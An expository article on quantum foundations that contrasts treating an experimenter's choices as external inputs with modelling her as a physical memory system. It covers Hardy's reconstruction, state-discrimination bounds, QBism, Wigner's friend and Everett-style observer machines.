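# Agents as External Choosers and Agents as Physical Subsystems

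## Two descriptions of one experimenter

In physics and the theory of rational choice, an agent is something that takes in information and acts on it. A person running an experiment is an agent and, on a broad reading, so is a thermostat. Theorists can treat agents in two ways. In the *external treatment*, the agent's choices are inputs that the theory does not explain. In the *physical treatment*, the agent is another system whose states obey the theory's laws. The contrast is sharpest in quantum theory, because the textbook rules give measurement a special role, but physicists can also write equations for the person who measures. It also appears in models of rational choice, where the theorist can keep the decision-maker separate from her world or make her part of it.

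Alice, an experimenter, receives photons (particles of light) one at a time from a source. She has a sheet of polaroid, a filter that passes light of one polarisation and absorbs the rest. For each photon, she either leaves the polaroid upright or tilts it by 45 degrees, then writes down whether the detector behind it clicks. Let $x$ be her setting, 0 for upright and 1 for tilted, and let $a$ be the outcome, 0 for a click and 1 for no click.

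Spekkens (2005), in *Contextuality for preparations, transformations and unsharp measurements*, uses polaroids along two different axes as an example of measurements in an *operational theory*. Such a theory treats preparations and measurements as lists of laboratory instructions and specifies only the probability of each outcome for each combination of instructions. For Alice, these are the probabilities $p(a|x)$ of outcome $a$ given setting $x$. If the source sends vertically polarised photons and the equipment is ideal, the upright polaroid always passes them, so $p(0|0)=1$, and the tilted one passes half of them, so $p(0|1)=\tfrac12$.

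This description represents Alice only by the letter $x$. Because $x$ stands to the right of the bar, the theory gives a prediction for either value of $x$ but no probability for the value itself. *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012) gives a reason not to treat the missing probability as a gap. A description of nature without free choices would not let anyone compute what follows from different starting conditions, so it arguably should not be called a theory. On this account, free choice is a property that physicists require of a theory, and they can require it without claiming that the world contains agents with free will.

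Suppose instead that someone describes Alice as a machine. Before each photon arrives, her memory holds a 0 or a 1, left there by an earlier process such as a coin toss or yesterday's plan. A 0 makes her leave the polaroid upright and a 1 makes her tilt it. The click, or its absence, then changes another part of her memory. The setting $x$ is now the content of a *memory register*, a physical system like the photon, and physics applies to how the register came to hold that value just as it applies to the photon's flight. Switching between the two descriptions would be mostly a change of notation in a classical world, but it is more than that in quantum theory, and explaining why requires a few concepts.

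### States, gates and records

A *qubit* is a quantum system with two basic states that one measurement can tell apart without error. The photon's polarisation is a qubit, with $|0\rangle$ for vertical and $|1\rangle$ for horizontal. All its other pure states are *superpositions* $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers (complex ones, in general) whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. Physicists call them amplitudes. Two superpositions come up constantly:

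$$|+\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle+|1\rangle\big),\qquad |-\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle-|1\rangle\big).$$

For the photon these are the two diagonal polarisations.

A measurement *in the Z basis* distinguishes $|0\rangle$ from $|1\rangle$, and a measurement *in the X basis* distinguishes $|+\rangle$ from $|-\rangle$. Alice's upright polaroid does the Z measurement and her tilted polaroid does the X measurement. The *Born rule* says that the probability of an outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude when the state is written in the measurement basis. A photon in the state $|+\rangle$ therefore passes the upright polaroid half the time and the tilted one every time. The result at the tilted polaroid distinguishes a superposition from ordinary ignorance, because a source that tossed a coin to send either a vertical or a horizontal photon would produce clicks half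 the time behind either polaroid.

After a measurement, the textbook rules assign a new state, a change called the *collapse* of the state. Someone who measures $|+\rangle$ in the Z basis and gets 0 describes the qubit as $|0\rangle$ from then on, and repeating the measurement gives 0 again.

An isolated system that nobody measures changes by *unitary evolution*. The change is reversible and acts on each term of a superposition separately, so its effect on the basic states determines its effect on every other state. The discussion below mainly uses two unitary operations, or *gates*. The *Hadamard gate* turns $|0\rangle$ into $|+\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|-\rangle$, and a second application turns them back. A Hadamard gate followed by a Z measurement therefore amounts to an X measurement, with result 0 standing for $|+\rangle$. The *CNOT gate* acts on two qubits and flips the second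 exactly when the first is $|1\rangle$.

A CNOT gate is also the simplest model of someone writing something down. Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022), in *Toys can't play*, couple a system to a memory qubit that starts in $|0\rangle$:

$$\big(\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle\big)|0\rangle\;\longrightarrow\;\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

The memory now matches the system in each term. If neither amplitude is zero, the result is *entangled*, meaning that the state of the pair cannot be described by giving one state for the system and another for the memory. The gate has correlated the memory with the system's 0-or-1 value, but has not given the memory a second copy of the superposition. The recording also disturbs the system. A photon that began as $|+\rangle$ would have been certain to pass a tilted polaroid before the recording, but passes it only half the time afterwards.

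As long as the record stays in the memory, a second CNOT gate can reverse the damage by erasing the memory and restoring $|+\rangle$. But if one molecule of air bounces off the notebook and carries away a trace of its contents, modelled here as a further CNOT gate from the memory to the molecule, erasing the memory no longer helps. The photon remains entangled with the molecule, so the X measurement still gives random results. This is *decoherence*, in which information about a system leaks into surroundings that nobody tracks. Anyone without access to those surroundings can then no longer distinguish superpositions from ordinary uncertainty. Decoherence also singles out a basis, roughly the set of states that the surroundings keep copying without disturbing them. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, regard the emergence of such a preferred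 basis as a hallmark of classical behaviour.

Decoherence explains why Alice never notices interference between two different entries in her notebook. It does not explain why she finds a single result there, or which entry is the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* points to this gap when it says that "somehow" one element of the preferred basis is supposed to be identifiable as the system's physical state.

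### Alice as a circuit

A full version of the second description of Alice must include something that settles her choice. Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio say that choices start with measurements. For example, people look at the weather to decide what to wear, and even a random decision has a physical source of randomness. An action is then a measurement followed by an operation that depends on the result. This is close to experimental practice, where, as *The Quantum Frontier* (2012) notes, a physical random process determines the setting.

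So let a coin qubit $C$ start in $|0\rangle$ and pass through a Hadamard gate. A CNOT gate records its value in the part of Alice's memory that holds her choice, $K$. If $K$ is 0, Alice leaves the photon $S$ alone; if $K$ is 1, she applies a Hadamard gate to it, which does the work of tilting the polaroid. A last CNOT gate records the photon's value in her notebook, $M$. (A real polaroid or detector would absorb the photon, and the circuit ignores that.) For a vertically polarised photon the final state, with the registers in the order $C$, $K$, $S$, $M$, is

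$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|0000\rangle+\tfrac12|1100\rangle+\tfrac12|1111\rangle.$$

By the Born rule, someone who reads Alice's two memories finds "upright, click" with probability $\tfrac12$, "tilted, click" with probability $\tfrac14$ and "tilted, no click" with probability $\tfrac14$. Dividing these by the probability of each setting gives $p(0|0)=1$ and $p(0|1)=\tfrac12$, as in the operational theory. The two descriptions therefore agree on the photon's statistics.

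The two descriptions differ first in how they treat Alice's choice of setting, $x$. The operational theory treats $x$ as a free parameter and conditions the outcome's probability on it, whereas the circuit gives a joint probability for $x$ and the outcome. The circuit also includes a cause of her choice, since without the first Hadamard gate she would leave the polaroid upright every time.

The two descriptions also differ about what happened. In the external treatment, Alice made one choice and saw one result, but the final state of the circuit has three terms and nothing marks any of them as the real one. This is the quantum *measurement problem*. Wigner's friend is a thought experiment that puts a person in the problem. An outsider, Wigner, describes a sealed laboratory in which his friend makes a measurement. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) notes that the friend obtains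 a definite outcome, while Wigner may describe the whole laboratory, including her memory, as an entangled superposition of different recorded outcomes. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, points out that the two accounts do not yet contradict each other about the value that the friend obtained. Contradictions require further assumptions and more elaborate set-ups.

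Most of that literature concerns the friend's *outcome*. Her *choice* has received much less attention, though it raises the same difficulty, as the letter $K$ in the circuit shows. In *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios*, Walleghem (2026) places the friend's choice inside the sealed laboratory, so that an outsider assigns an entangled state to her and the qubit that carries her choice. Walleghem also observes that existing interpretations of quantum theory treat interventions mainly as external inputs.

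Another difference is that Alice's memory is now an object that other people can experiment on, a feature that *Multi-agent paradoxes beyond quantum theory* (2019) includes in its definition of an agent. But a physicist who models Alice as a machine still treats herself as external. The probabilities $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ came from applying the Born rule to Alice's registers, which means that someone outside the circuit reads them. Someone also chose to start the coin qubit in $|0\rangle$. Hausmann and colleagues describe modelling Alice this way as moving the Heisenberg cut, the line between what the theory describes and whoever uses the theory, up one level.

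This makes it hard to call either treatment simply mistaken, though both have committed defenders. In QBism, an interpretation of quantum theory, a quantum state expresses one agent's degrees of belief about the experiences that may follow her actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its leading proponents take agents, actions and experiences as primitive terms that neither need nor allow a precise physical specification. Hausmann and colleagues start from the opposite view, that a theory claiming to be universal should model observers as physical systems with concrete memories. Grinbaum (2025), in *Agency under indefinite causality*, reaches a related conclusion from within the operational tradition, arguing that reconciling operational quantum theory with the physics of spacetime requires defining agents within the theory itself.

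### What counts as an agent

Described as a circuit, Alice consists of two memory qubits and a few gates. Whether she counts as an agent depends on how strict a definition one uses.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, take their definition from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook: an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The simplest agent they ran on a quantum processor has a single memory qubit. It records a 0 or a 1 from another qubit, then switches a third qubit on or leaves it off accordingly. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) applies the same idea over many steps, with an agent that receives an input, emits an output and updates its memory at each one. The circuit for Alice is an agent in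 this minimal sense.

Some definitions of an agent require less. *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (2020) uses "agent", "observer" and the memory register interchangeably, so a system that records counts as an agent even if it doesn't act. In Grinbaum's minimal algebraic view, an agent is a collection of inputs and outputs with a name, such as "Alice", and needs no memory.

Other definitions require much more. Adlam and her colleagues require an agent to model the world, use that model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and be able to perform the best one reliably. A thermostat fails that test. So does the circuit, because the coin qubit determines its action without any comparison of the polaroid's two positions. No single definition suits every purpose. The minimal one is enough for asking how a choice or a record could be a physical process. But a demonstration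 that a qubit can store a result and trigger a gate is not evidence about deliberation. Questions about deliberation or about predicting one's own behaviour need the stronger definitions.

Alice's case raises one question about what a theorist can express about agency under each treatment. The answer may depend on what the agent does, since the external treatment might work well for an agent who chooses a setting but fail for one who reasons about other agents.

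The other question is whether making the agent a subsystem already makes it an *embedded agent*. In the theory of rational agency, that term means an agent that is made of the same stuff as its environment, is smaller than it, and is open to any change that the environment can physically inflict. Laux and Cavalcanti use "embedded" differently, for an agent inside the quantum system being described. Alice the circuit is made of qubits, as her surroundings are, and she is only a part of the whole. But the photon can affect her only through the CNOT gate that writes in her notebook. Her *policy*, the rule that takes her from what she has in memory to what she does, is set by the fixed pattern of gates, and no state of the photon can alter it. The most elaborate agent in Laux and Cavalcanti's experiment, which places bets, also has a fixed policy, because the experimenters worked out its betting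 rule in advance and the circuit executes it. A human Alice's policy is in her brain, where a fever or a blow to the head can change it. Fixed gates are an idealisation, and a fuller description could include the hardware that implements them and let it break. But someone would then have to specify the laws and starting state of the larger system, and it is not obvious whether this would close the gap between subsystem and embedded agent or only move it to the boundary of that larger system.

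## How a theory works when the agent's choices are inputs to it

To apply the external treatment, a physicist only needs to know which settings Alice can choose and which outcomes she can tell apart. Physicists have recovered a surprising amount of quantum theory from that starting point. In *Quantum Theory From Five Reasonable Axioms* (2001), Hardy imagines three devices, each with a knob. The first prepares a system and releases it when someone presses a button, the second transforms the system, and the third measures it and displays a number. Hardy thinks that any experiment, quantum or classical, fits this pattern, and he doesn't need to describe the experimentalist who turns the knobs.

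### States as lists of probabilities

Suppose Alice's source can prepare a photon in the state $|0\rangle$ (vertical) or $|+\rangle$ (diagonal), and she can make a Z or an X measurement. The Born rule gives the probability of outcome 0, the click behind the polaroid:

| Preparation | Z (upright polaroid) | X (tilted polaroid) |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert 0\rangle$ | 1 | ½ |
| $\lvert +\rangle$ | ½ | 1 |

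If the table had a column for every possible measurement, each row would contain all the theory's predictions for that preparation. Hardy therefore defines a *state* as any mathematical object from which one can calculate the probability of every outcome of every measurement. The full row is one such object, but a few of its entries determine the rest. He calls the smallest sufficient number of probabilities $K$. $N$ is the largest number of states that a single measurement can reliably distinguish.

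For a ball in one of $N$ boxes, the probabilities of finding it in each box are enough, so $K=N$. (Hardy allows for the ball being absent, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 and the last one is not redundant.) For a quantum system $K=N^2$, so a qubit, with $N=2$, needs four numbers. One suitable list gives the probability that the photon is present, then the probabilities of outcome 0 for Z, X and a third measurement, Y, which separates the two circular polarisations. The state $|0\rangle$ becomes $(1,1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $|+\rangle$ becomes $(1,\tfrac12,1,\tfrac12)$. A source that sends vertical or horizontal photons with equal probability has the list $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which differs from that of $|+\rangle$ only in the X entry.

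An outcome of a measurement then amounts to a list of weights. Multiply each entry of the state by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the probability of that outcome. If Alice tilts her polaroid 22.5 degrees from the vertical, on the side away from the diagonal, the weights for a click are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac1{\sqrt2},-\tfrac1{\sqrt2},0)$. For a photon that is certainly present, this gives

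$$p(\text{click})=\tfrac12+\frac{p_Z-p_X}{\sqrt2},$$

where $p_Z$ and $p_X$ are the entries in the table above. The result is about 0.854 for $|0\rangle$ and 0.146 for $|+\rangle$, and Alice can calculate both before she has ever turned the polaroid to that angle.

The first of Hardy's five axioms is that relative frequencies settle down to stable probabilities in long runs. The second is that $K$ depends only on $N$ and is as small as the other axioms allow. The third is that a system restricted to $M$ of its distinguishable states behaves like any system with $N=M$. The fourth is that when two systems make up a larger one, their values of $N$ multiply, and so do their values of $K$. The fifth is that a continuous reversible transformation connects any two pure states (states that no mixture of other preparations can reproduce). From these Hardy shows that $K=N^r$ for some whole number $r$.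 The continuity axiom excludes $r=1$, because a ball that can be in only finitely many boxes cannot pass smoothly from one to the next, whereas a polarisation can rotate smoothly from vertical to horizontal. Since $K$ must be as small as possible, $r=2$. Deleting the word "continuous" from the fifth axiom gives classical probability theory.

Physicists call a derivation of this kind a *reconstruction*. According to Goyal's *Systematizing the Interpretation of Quantum Theory via Reconstruction* (2025), they have produced many reconstructions of the basic finite-dimensional theory in the twenty-five years since Hardy's, and have also reconstructed the quantum wave equations and the rules for identical particles.

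### Boxes, wires and later choices

An experiment usually has more than one step, so the framework needs rules for combining devices. *Informational derivation of Quantum Theory* (Chiribella, D'Ariano and Perinotti, 2010) represents each use of a device as a box. A system enters along one wire and leaves along another, and the box may display an outcome. Two boxes can be connected in sequence if the second accepts the type of system that leaves the first. A box with no incoming wire is a preparation, and a box with no outgoing wire is a final measurement. If a circuit begins with preparations and ends with measurements, leaving no wire unconnected, the theory gives a joint probability for the displayed outcomes.

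One of their axioms, *causality*, concerns choices directly. The probability of an outcome may not depend on which measurements someone will choose to make later. Say Alice uses setting $x$ and sees outcome $a$, and Bob later uses setting $y$ and sees $b$. Causality then requires

$$\sum_b p(a,b|x,y)=p(a|x)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

The sum on the left is the probability that Alice sees $a$, whatever Bob later finds. If it varied with Bob's setting $y$, he could send messages into the past by choosing $y$.

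*Computation in generalised probabilistic theories* (2014) points out that theories without causality are not obviously pathological, as long as no later choice depends on an earlier outcome. Suppose that in some theory Alice's outcome always equals Bob's later setting. If Bob's setting is fixed in advance, this is only a strange correlation. But suppose Alice tells Bob her outcome, and he always chooses the opposite setting. If she sees 0, he chooses 1, so she should have seen 1. No assignment of probabilities is consistent with both the theory and Bob's rule.

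This matters for agency because a theory that treats settings as inputs leaves the agent's policy open, and an agent with a memory may have a policy that uses earlier outcomes. The theorist has to make sure that the probabilities remain sensible for all such policies. Causality does this for experiments whose steps have a definite order. (Formalisms that drop the definite order, such as process matrices, need other conditions.)

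Hardy later gave up the fixed order of steps, "prepare, then measure", because he wanted a framework that could accommodate quantum gravity, in which the order of events may be indefinite. In *Probability Theories with Dynamic Causal Structure* (2005), he started instead by proposing that a physical theory, "whatever else it does, must correlate recorded data", and that data record both actions and observations. For example, lifting a rock and letting go is an action, and that it fell on one's toe is an observation.

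Hardy's *Towards Quantum Gravity* (2006) gives a procedure for treating the agent's choices as inputs. At each place and time, the experimenter writes a card recording the location, the knob setting and the result. For instance, a card might record that at 02:52 a magnet stood at 55 degrees and the "spin up" detector clicked. A rule, $F$, fixes the setting for each location. Hardy imagines doing many runs for every possible $F$ and sending all the cards to a man in a sealed room, who has to find the theory from the cards alone. The man can work out how often a result follows a setting. If he counted how often each setting occurs, he would learn only how somebody had organised the runs. Grinbaum, who treats agents as labelled groups of inputs and outputs, takes a card to be the agent.

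### What any agent could achieve

Suppose the source sends Alice one photon, in the state $|0\rangle$ or $|+\rangle$ with equal probability, and she has to say which. If she makes a Z measurement and gets 1, the photon must have been $|+\rangle$, because $|0\rangle$ never gives that outcome. If she gets 0, her better guess is $|0\rangle$. With this strategy she is right whenever the source sent $|0\rangle$ and half the time when it sent $|+\rangle$, a success rate of 75 per cent. An X measurement gives the same success rate, with the roles of the two states exchanged.

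The 22.5-degree tilt is better than both. She now guesses $|0\rangle$ if there is a click and $|+\rangle$ if there isn't. She is right 85.4 per cent of the time in either case, by the probabilities already calculated.

Could someone with better equipment improve on this? However elaborate the strategy, it ends in one of two answers, so one can gather all the outcomes that lead to the answer "$|0\rangle$" into a single matrix $A$. The remaining outcomes then correspond to $I-A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the standard form of quantum theory that Hardy summarises, the probability of an outcome is $\mathrm{tr}(A\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the matrix for the state and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. The success rate is therefore

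$$\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(A\rho_0)+\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}\big((I-A)\rho_+\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(A(\rho_0-\rho_+)\big),$$

with

$$\rho_0-\rho_+=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this difference are $+1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues of $A$ do too, so the success rate is highest when $A$ includes all of the positive part and none of the negative. The success rate is therefore at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2\sqrt2}$, or about 85.4 per cent, which the tilted polaroid already reaches.

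This calculation does not include Alice's memory, speed or material. Whether she tosses coins or runs the photon through a quantum computer of any size, her strategy can be described by some matrix $A$ with the same limits. The external treatment works best in cases like this. Describing Alice as a particular circuit would give only that circuit's success rate. To find the rate that no circuit could beat, one has to consider every possible circuit, so the result no longer depends on the details of any particular one. Cryptographers rely on such limits because they cannot inspect an eavesdropper's equipment.

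The claim that no agent can do better doesn't imply that some agent can do this well. The polaroid establishes the second claim here, but in general it rests on an assumption about which boxes exist. One reconstruction, by Masanes and Müller, requires that all mathematically well-defined measurements on a one-bit system be allowed. Chiribella and colleagues object that this requirement has no elementary physical meaning. *Probabilistic theories with purification* (2009), an earlier paper of theirs, starts from a principle about states and derives a similar conclusion for transformations, that every mathematically admissible one is feasible. "Feasible" means that the theory contains such a box, which doesn't imply that anyone could build one.

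### What the table leaves blank

Nothing so far implies that Alice will choose the best angle, and she might have good reason not to. If she measures Z, she is never wrong when she answers "$|+\rangle$". So if a false "$|+\rangle$" would do her great harm, she should measure Z and accept being right only 75 per cent of the time. The table is the same whichever outcome she cares about, so her goals have to come from outside it.

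The table also doesn't show how often the source sends each state. The game stipulated that $|0\rangle$ and $|+\rangle$ were equally likely. If the source had sent $|0\rangle$ nine times in ten, Alice could have answered "$|0\rangle$" without measuring and been right 90 per cent of the time, and the best measurement would have raised that only to about 95 per cent. The probability that the circuit gave for Alice's setting is missing from the table too.

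The framework also leaves out the resources that choosing requires, such as the effort of turning the polaroid or the notebook space that a complicated policy would use up, unless the theorist adds them. And because a knob setting is just a label, the framework doesn't describe what sort of physical system could select it, so it gives the consequences of choosing 22.5 degrees even if the world contains nothing that could choose.

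A physicist who wants to know how photons behave doesn't need to describe how the agent makes its choices. Leaving this out may be only a convenience, or it may be a clue to what quantum theory is about.

### Is quantum theory about agents?

QBists take the second view. They treat quantum theory as an addition to decision theory; Christopher Fuchs, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a "users' manual". Like the probability calculus, it leaves out Alice's goals because it is a set of rules for keeping her expectations consistent with one another. For a QBist, a measurement is any action that an agent takes on the world, and its outcome is the experience that follows for her. Two equally rational agents may assign different states to the same photon. On this reading, 85.4 per cent is the highest success rate that Alice can consistently expect of herself.

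The QBist version of the Born rule makes the idea concrete. It relates Alice's expectations for a measurement she will make to her expectations for a reference measurement that she will not make. For a qubit the reference measurement has four outcomes, $i=1$ to 4, and the rule is

$$q(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[3p(i)-\tfrac12\big]\,r(j|i),$$

where $p(i)$ is her probability for reference outcome $i$, and $r(j|i)$ her probability for outcome $j$ of the actual measurement if she had first made the reference one and got $i$. Suppose one of the four reference outcomes corresponds to $|0\rangle$ and Alice is sure that the photon is in that state. Then her values of $p(i)$ are $\tfrac12,\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac16$, and her probabilities for a later Z outcome of 0 are $1,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13$. Ordinary averaging gives $\tfrac23$, which is correct if she really makes the reference measurement first.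 If she skips it, the bracket turns the four weights into $1,0,0,0$ and the answer is 1, as in the table. So Alice may not reason as though the reference measurement had some result that she merely failed to look up.

Healey, in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, objects that this form of the rule makes sense only for systems with finitely many distinguishable states, while physicists apply the Born rule successfully to many others. He still treats quantum theory as a source of advice, but makes a quantum state relative to an "agent-situation", a region of spacetime plus the physical processes that would let someone there learn about events elsewhere. Nobody has to be in the region. This fits the discrimination bound fairly well, since the bound also concerns what someone could do with the photon, whether or not anyone tries.

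In *Reconstructing the Quantum World* (2025), a talk at the Perimeter Institute, Fraser argued against the "agentive turn", the shift towards reading quantum theory as being about what agents can do rather than how matter behaves. The success of reconstructions has persuaded some people to adopt this reading, but Fraser argued that this success does not support it and is incompatible with it. He also claimed that the operational principles can be read clearly without agents, and that the operational language is still useful as a heuristic.

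The weaker part of this claim, that the success of reconstructions is no evidence for an agent-centred reading, has good independent support. Hardy's axioms define probability by relative frequency, yet *Quantum theory from four of Hardy's axioms* shows that his programme can be restated straightforwardly in Bayesian terms, with probabilities as degrees of belief. *On the notion of reconstruction of quantum theory* concludes more generally that a reconstruction's derivation does not depend on the philosophy behind it. If so, the derivation's success cannot favour one philosophy over another. Goyal adds that applying classical mechanics also takes practical procedures for marking off the system, environment, observer, agent and rest of the universe, yet hardly anyone concludes that Newton's laws are about agents.

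Incompatibility is much harder to establish. Berghofer's *Quantum Reconstructions as Stepping Stones toward ψ-Doxastic Interpretations?* (2024) describes one source of friction. If quantum states are beliefs, the principles of a reconstruction have to avoid words that imply truth, such as "know", and use words like "believe" instead. But QBists might only need to reword the principles, and the Bayesian version of Hardy's axioms suggests that they can do at least part of this.

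It is also not clear that QBists hold the view that Fraser attacks. In *Some Negative Remarks on Operational Approaches to Quantum Theory* (2014), Fuchs and Stacey complain that the reconstructions are *too* operational. Fuchs had hoped that once physicists had explained as much of the theory as possible in terms of information, what remained would be a statement about the world, independent of agents. He found no such statement in the published axioms. His own candidate is Asher Peres's slogan that unperformed experiments have no results, which is close to what the reference measurement illustrates. So at least one founder of QBism wanted the agent in the manual and also wanted to know what the world must be like for the manual to work.

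In his essay "Against 'measurement'", John Bell argued that the word has no place in a formulation of quantum mechanics meant to be physically precise. His objection applies to any theory that takes measurement as a basic notion, with or without agents. Textbook quantum theory has one rule for isolated systems and another for measured ones, so if the theory does not define measurement, it does not determine which rule applies to a given piece of matter. The table of probabilities has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide that the polaroid and detector count as a measuring box before the table applies to them. Tim Maudlin, quoted by Berghofer in *Defending the Quantum Reconstruction Program* (2024), similarly argues that a precise theory should specify what exists and how it behaves, and that its fundamental postulates should avoid "observation", "system" and "apparatus" as well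 as "measurement".

QBists can agree that "measurement" is not a term of physics, since for them it describes something an agent does. Operationalists who are not QBists need another answer, and Hardy answers that he uses the operational approach as scaffolding. Data about settings and results are a safe place to start because every theory has to account for them. Once the mathematics is in place, one may remove the scaffolding and read the mathematics as a description of the world. His precedent is special relativity, which Einstein built from operational reasoning about clocks and light signals and Minkowski later recast as a theory of spacetime. However, Grinbaum recalls Heisenberg's report of a conversation in which Einstein called it nonsense to found a theory on observable quantities alone, because the theory determines what one can observe.

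The scaffolding reply in effect concedes to Bell that, if the finished theory is to describe the world, someone still has to replace the word "measurement" with a physical account. Berghofer argues, on the other side, that people who want a theory without observers are in an awkward position if the best explanation of its mathematics is operational, because they must state the theory in one vocabulary and explain it in another. This is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and Minkowski's spacetime shows that physicists can accept it.

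A more technical reply uses *purification*, the postulate that separates quantum theory from classical information theory in the derivation by Chiribella and colleagues. It implies that incomplete knowledge of a system is always compatible with complete knowledge of a larger one. They note that it also lets a physicist move the Heisenberg cut at will, by treating a measuring device as one more system that interacts reversibly with the photon. This partly answers Bell, because no particular device has to be a measuring box by nature. But wherever the physicist places the cut, a box on the far side of it still displays an outcome.

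Hardy thinks the observer who collects the data can be part of the system under study, and he remarks that one might argue she always is, since the data could hardly be collected otherwise. But data are physical, whether on paper, in a computer or in a brain, and he worried that a record might disturb the experiment it records. For example, a computer that stored its bits in the positions of large rocks would be a poor choice beside a sensitive gravitational experiment. To allow for this, he assumes that there are devices that can store and process data without the particular data appreciably changing the probabilities. This assumption covers keeping and processing records, but not how the observer comes to turn one knob rather than another.

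## How an agent is modelled as a physical system with senses, memory and outputs

A machine with a memory is the simplest physical account of how an observer comes to turn one knob and leave another alone. Let $m$ be what the memory holds, $s$ the input that arrives through the machine's senses, and $a$ its output. At each step,

$$m'=f(m,s),\qquad a=g(m').$$

The function $f$ turns the old memory and the new input into an updated memory, and $g$ turns the updated memory into an output. Together they make up the machine's policy. Alice's setting, which the operational theory takes as given, is now an output, and the detector's click or silence is an input. So the letter $a$, which used to stand for an outcome, stands for an action here.

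Suppose Alice tilts her polaroid for the next photon whenever it has blocked an odd number of photons so far. Let $s$ be 0 for a click and 1 for silence. One bit of memory, $m$, is enough to follow this rule. It starts at 0 and flips whenever $s=1$, so $f(m,s)=m\oplus s$, where $\oplus$ is addition with $1\oplus1=0$. The function $g$ tilts the polaroid when $m'=1$.

Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Laux and Cavalcanti follow, describes behaviour without mentioning memory. An *agent function* assigns an action to every *percept sequence*, the complete history of what the agent has perceived. A machine that starts with memory $m_0$ and receives the inputs $s_1,\dots,s_t$ produces the output

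$$a_t=g\big(f(\dots f(f(m_0,s_1),s_2)\dots,s_t)\big),$$

so it has exactly one agent function. The reverse does not hold, because some agent functions are beyond any machine with a finite memory. One example is "tilt if the polaroid has blocked more photons than it has let through". A memory of $k$ bits has only $2^k$ possible contents. So if one compares runs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $2^k+1$ blocked photons, at least two of the runs must leave the memory in the same state. Say they are the runs of 3 and 5, and three photons then pass. The rule requires an upright polaroid after the shorter run, because the score is 3 to 3, and a tilted one after the longer run. The machine cannot tell the two histories apart, so it gets one of them wrong.

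Different machines can also have the same agent function. To follow the odd-number rule, Alice could keep a list of every result and recount it each time. Someone who saw only her inputs and outputs could not tell this method from the one-bit method.

### Everett's machines and their successors

Everett (1957), in *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, described a machine of this kind within quantum theory. He wanted to apply the theory to a closed universe, which has no outside observer, so he dropped the collapse of the state, kept unitary evolution as the only kind of change, and had to describe observers as physical systems. He modelled them as "automatically functioning machines" with senses and recording devices, able to decide on future experiments from past results. He noted that if such a machine records its input at once, its actions depend only on its memory, which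 is why $g$ above takes only $m'$. In his account, the memory could consist of holes in a paper tape or of brain cells.

Everett required two things of a good observation. If the result is already certain, the observation must leave the system's state unchanged, so that repeating it gives the same result. And each possible result must change the memory in a different way. A CNOT gate from the system to a blank memory qubit meets both requirements. If the machine observes $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$ twice and uses a new memory qubit each time, the final state is

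$$\alpha|0\rangle|00\rangle+\beta|1\rangle|11\rangle.$$

The two records agree in both terms. The memory in each term is the same as it would be if the state had collapsed at the first observation, although no collapse took place.

It is less clear how many observers there now are. In *Theory of the Universal Wave Function*, Everett wrote of one observer when he meant the physical machine and of several when he meant the different experiences. If the machine tilts a polaroid only when it records a 1, the polaroid ends up in a superposition of upright and tilted, and it is similarly hard to say whether the machine tilted it or left it upright.

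Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle later called an observer inside the universe it observes an *information gathering and utilizing system*, or IGUS. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) summarises a version by Hartle in which the IGUS has a row of registers. New data enter the first register, the data already stored move along one place, and the oldest data disappear. One process builds a model of the world from the contents of the registers. Another combines the model with the newest data to predict what will happen and to act. In the notation above, $f$ shifts the registers and updates the model, and $g$ makes the prediction and produces the action.

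Paul Benioff's *quantum robots*, from the late 1990s, are mobile quantum systems that carry a quantum computer. They alternate between a computation phase, in which a robot records the state of its neighbourhood and computes its next action, and an action phase, in which it moves or changes something nearby. Benioff's robots have the same division between $f$ and $g$, but every part of the machine is explicitly quantum.

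*Multi-agent paradoxes beyond quantum theory*, by Vilasini, Nurgalieva and del Rio, gives each agent a memory, which is a physical system, and a *knowledge operator* $K_i$, where $K_i\phi$ means that agent $i$ knows the statement $\phi$. If an agent knows $\phi$ and knows that $\phi$ implies $\psi$, she knows $\psi$. If she trusts another agent and knows that he knows $\phi$, she knows $\phi$ too. One person can count as two agents under this definition. For example, if somebody is going to tamper with Alice's memory at noon, Bob can trust the morning Alice but not the afternoon Alice. The paper treats its agents as ideal reasoners, and suggests that a more realistic account might include the time or memory that each deduction uses.

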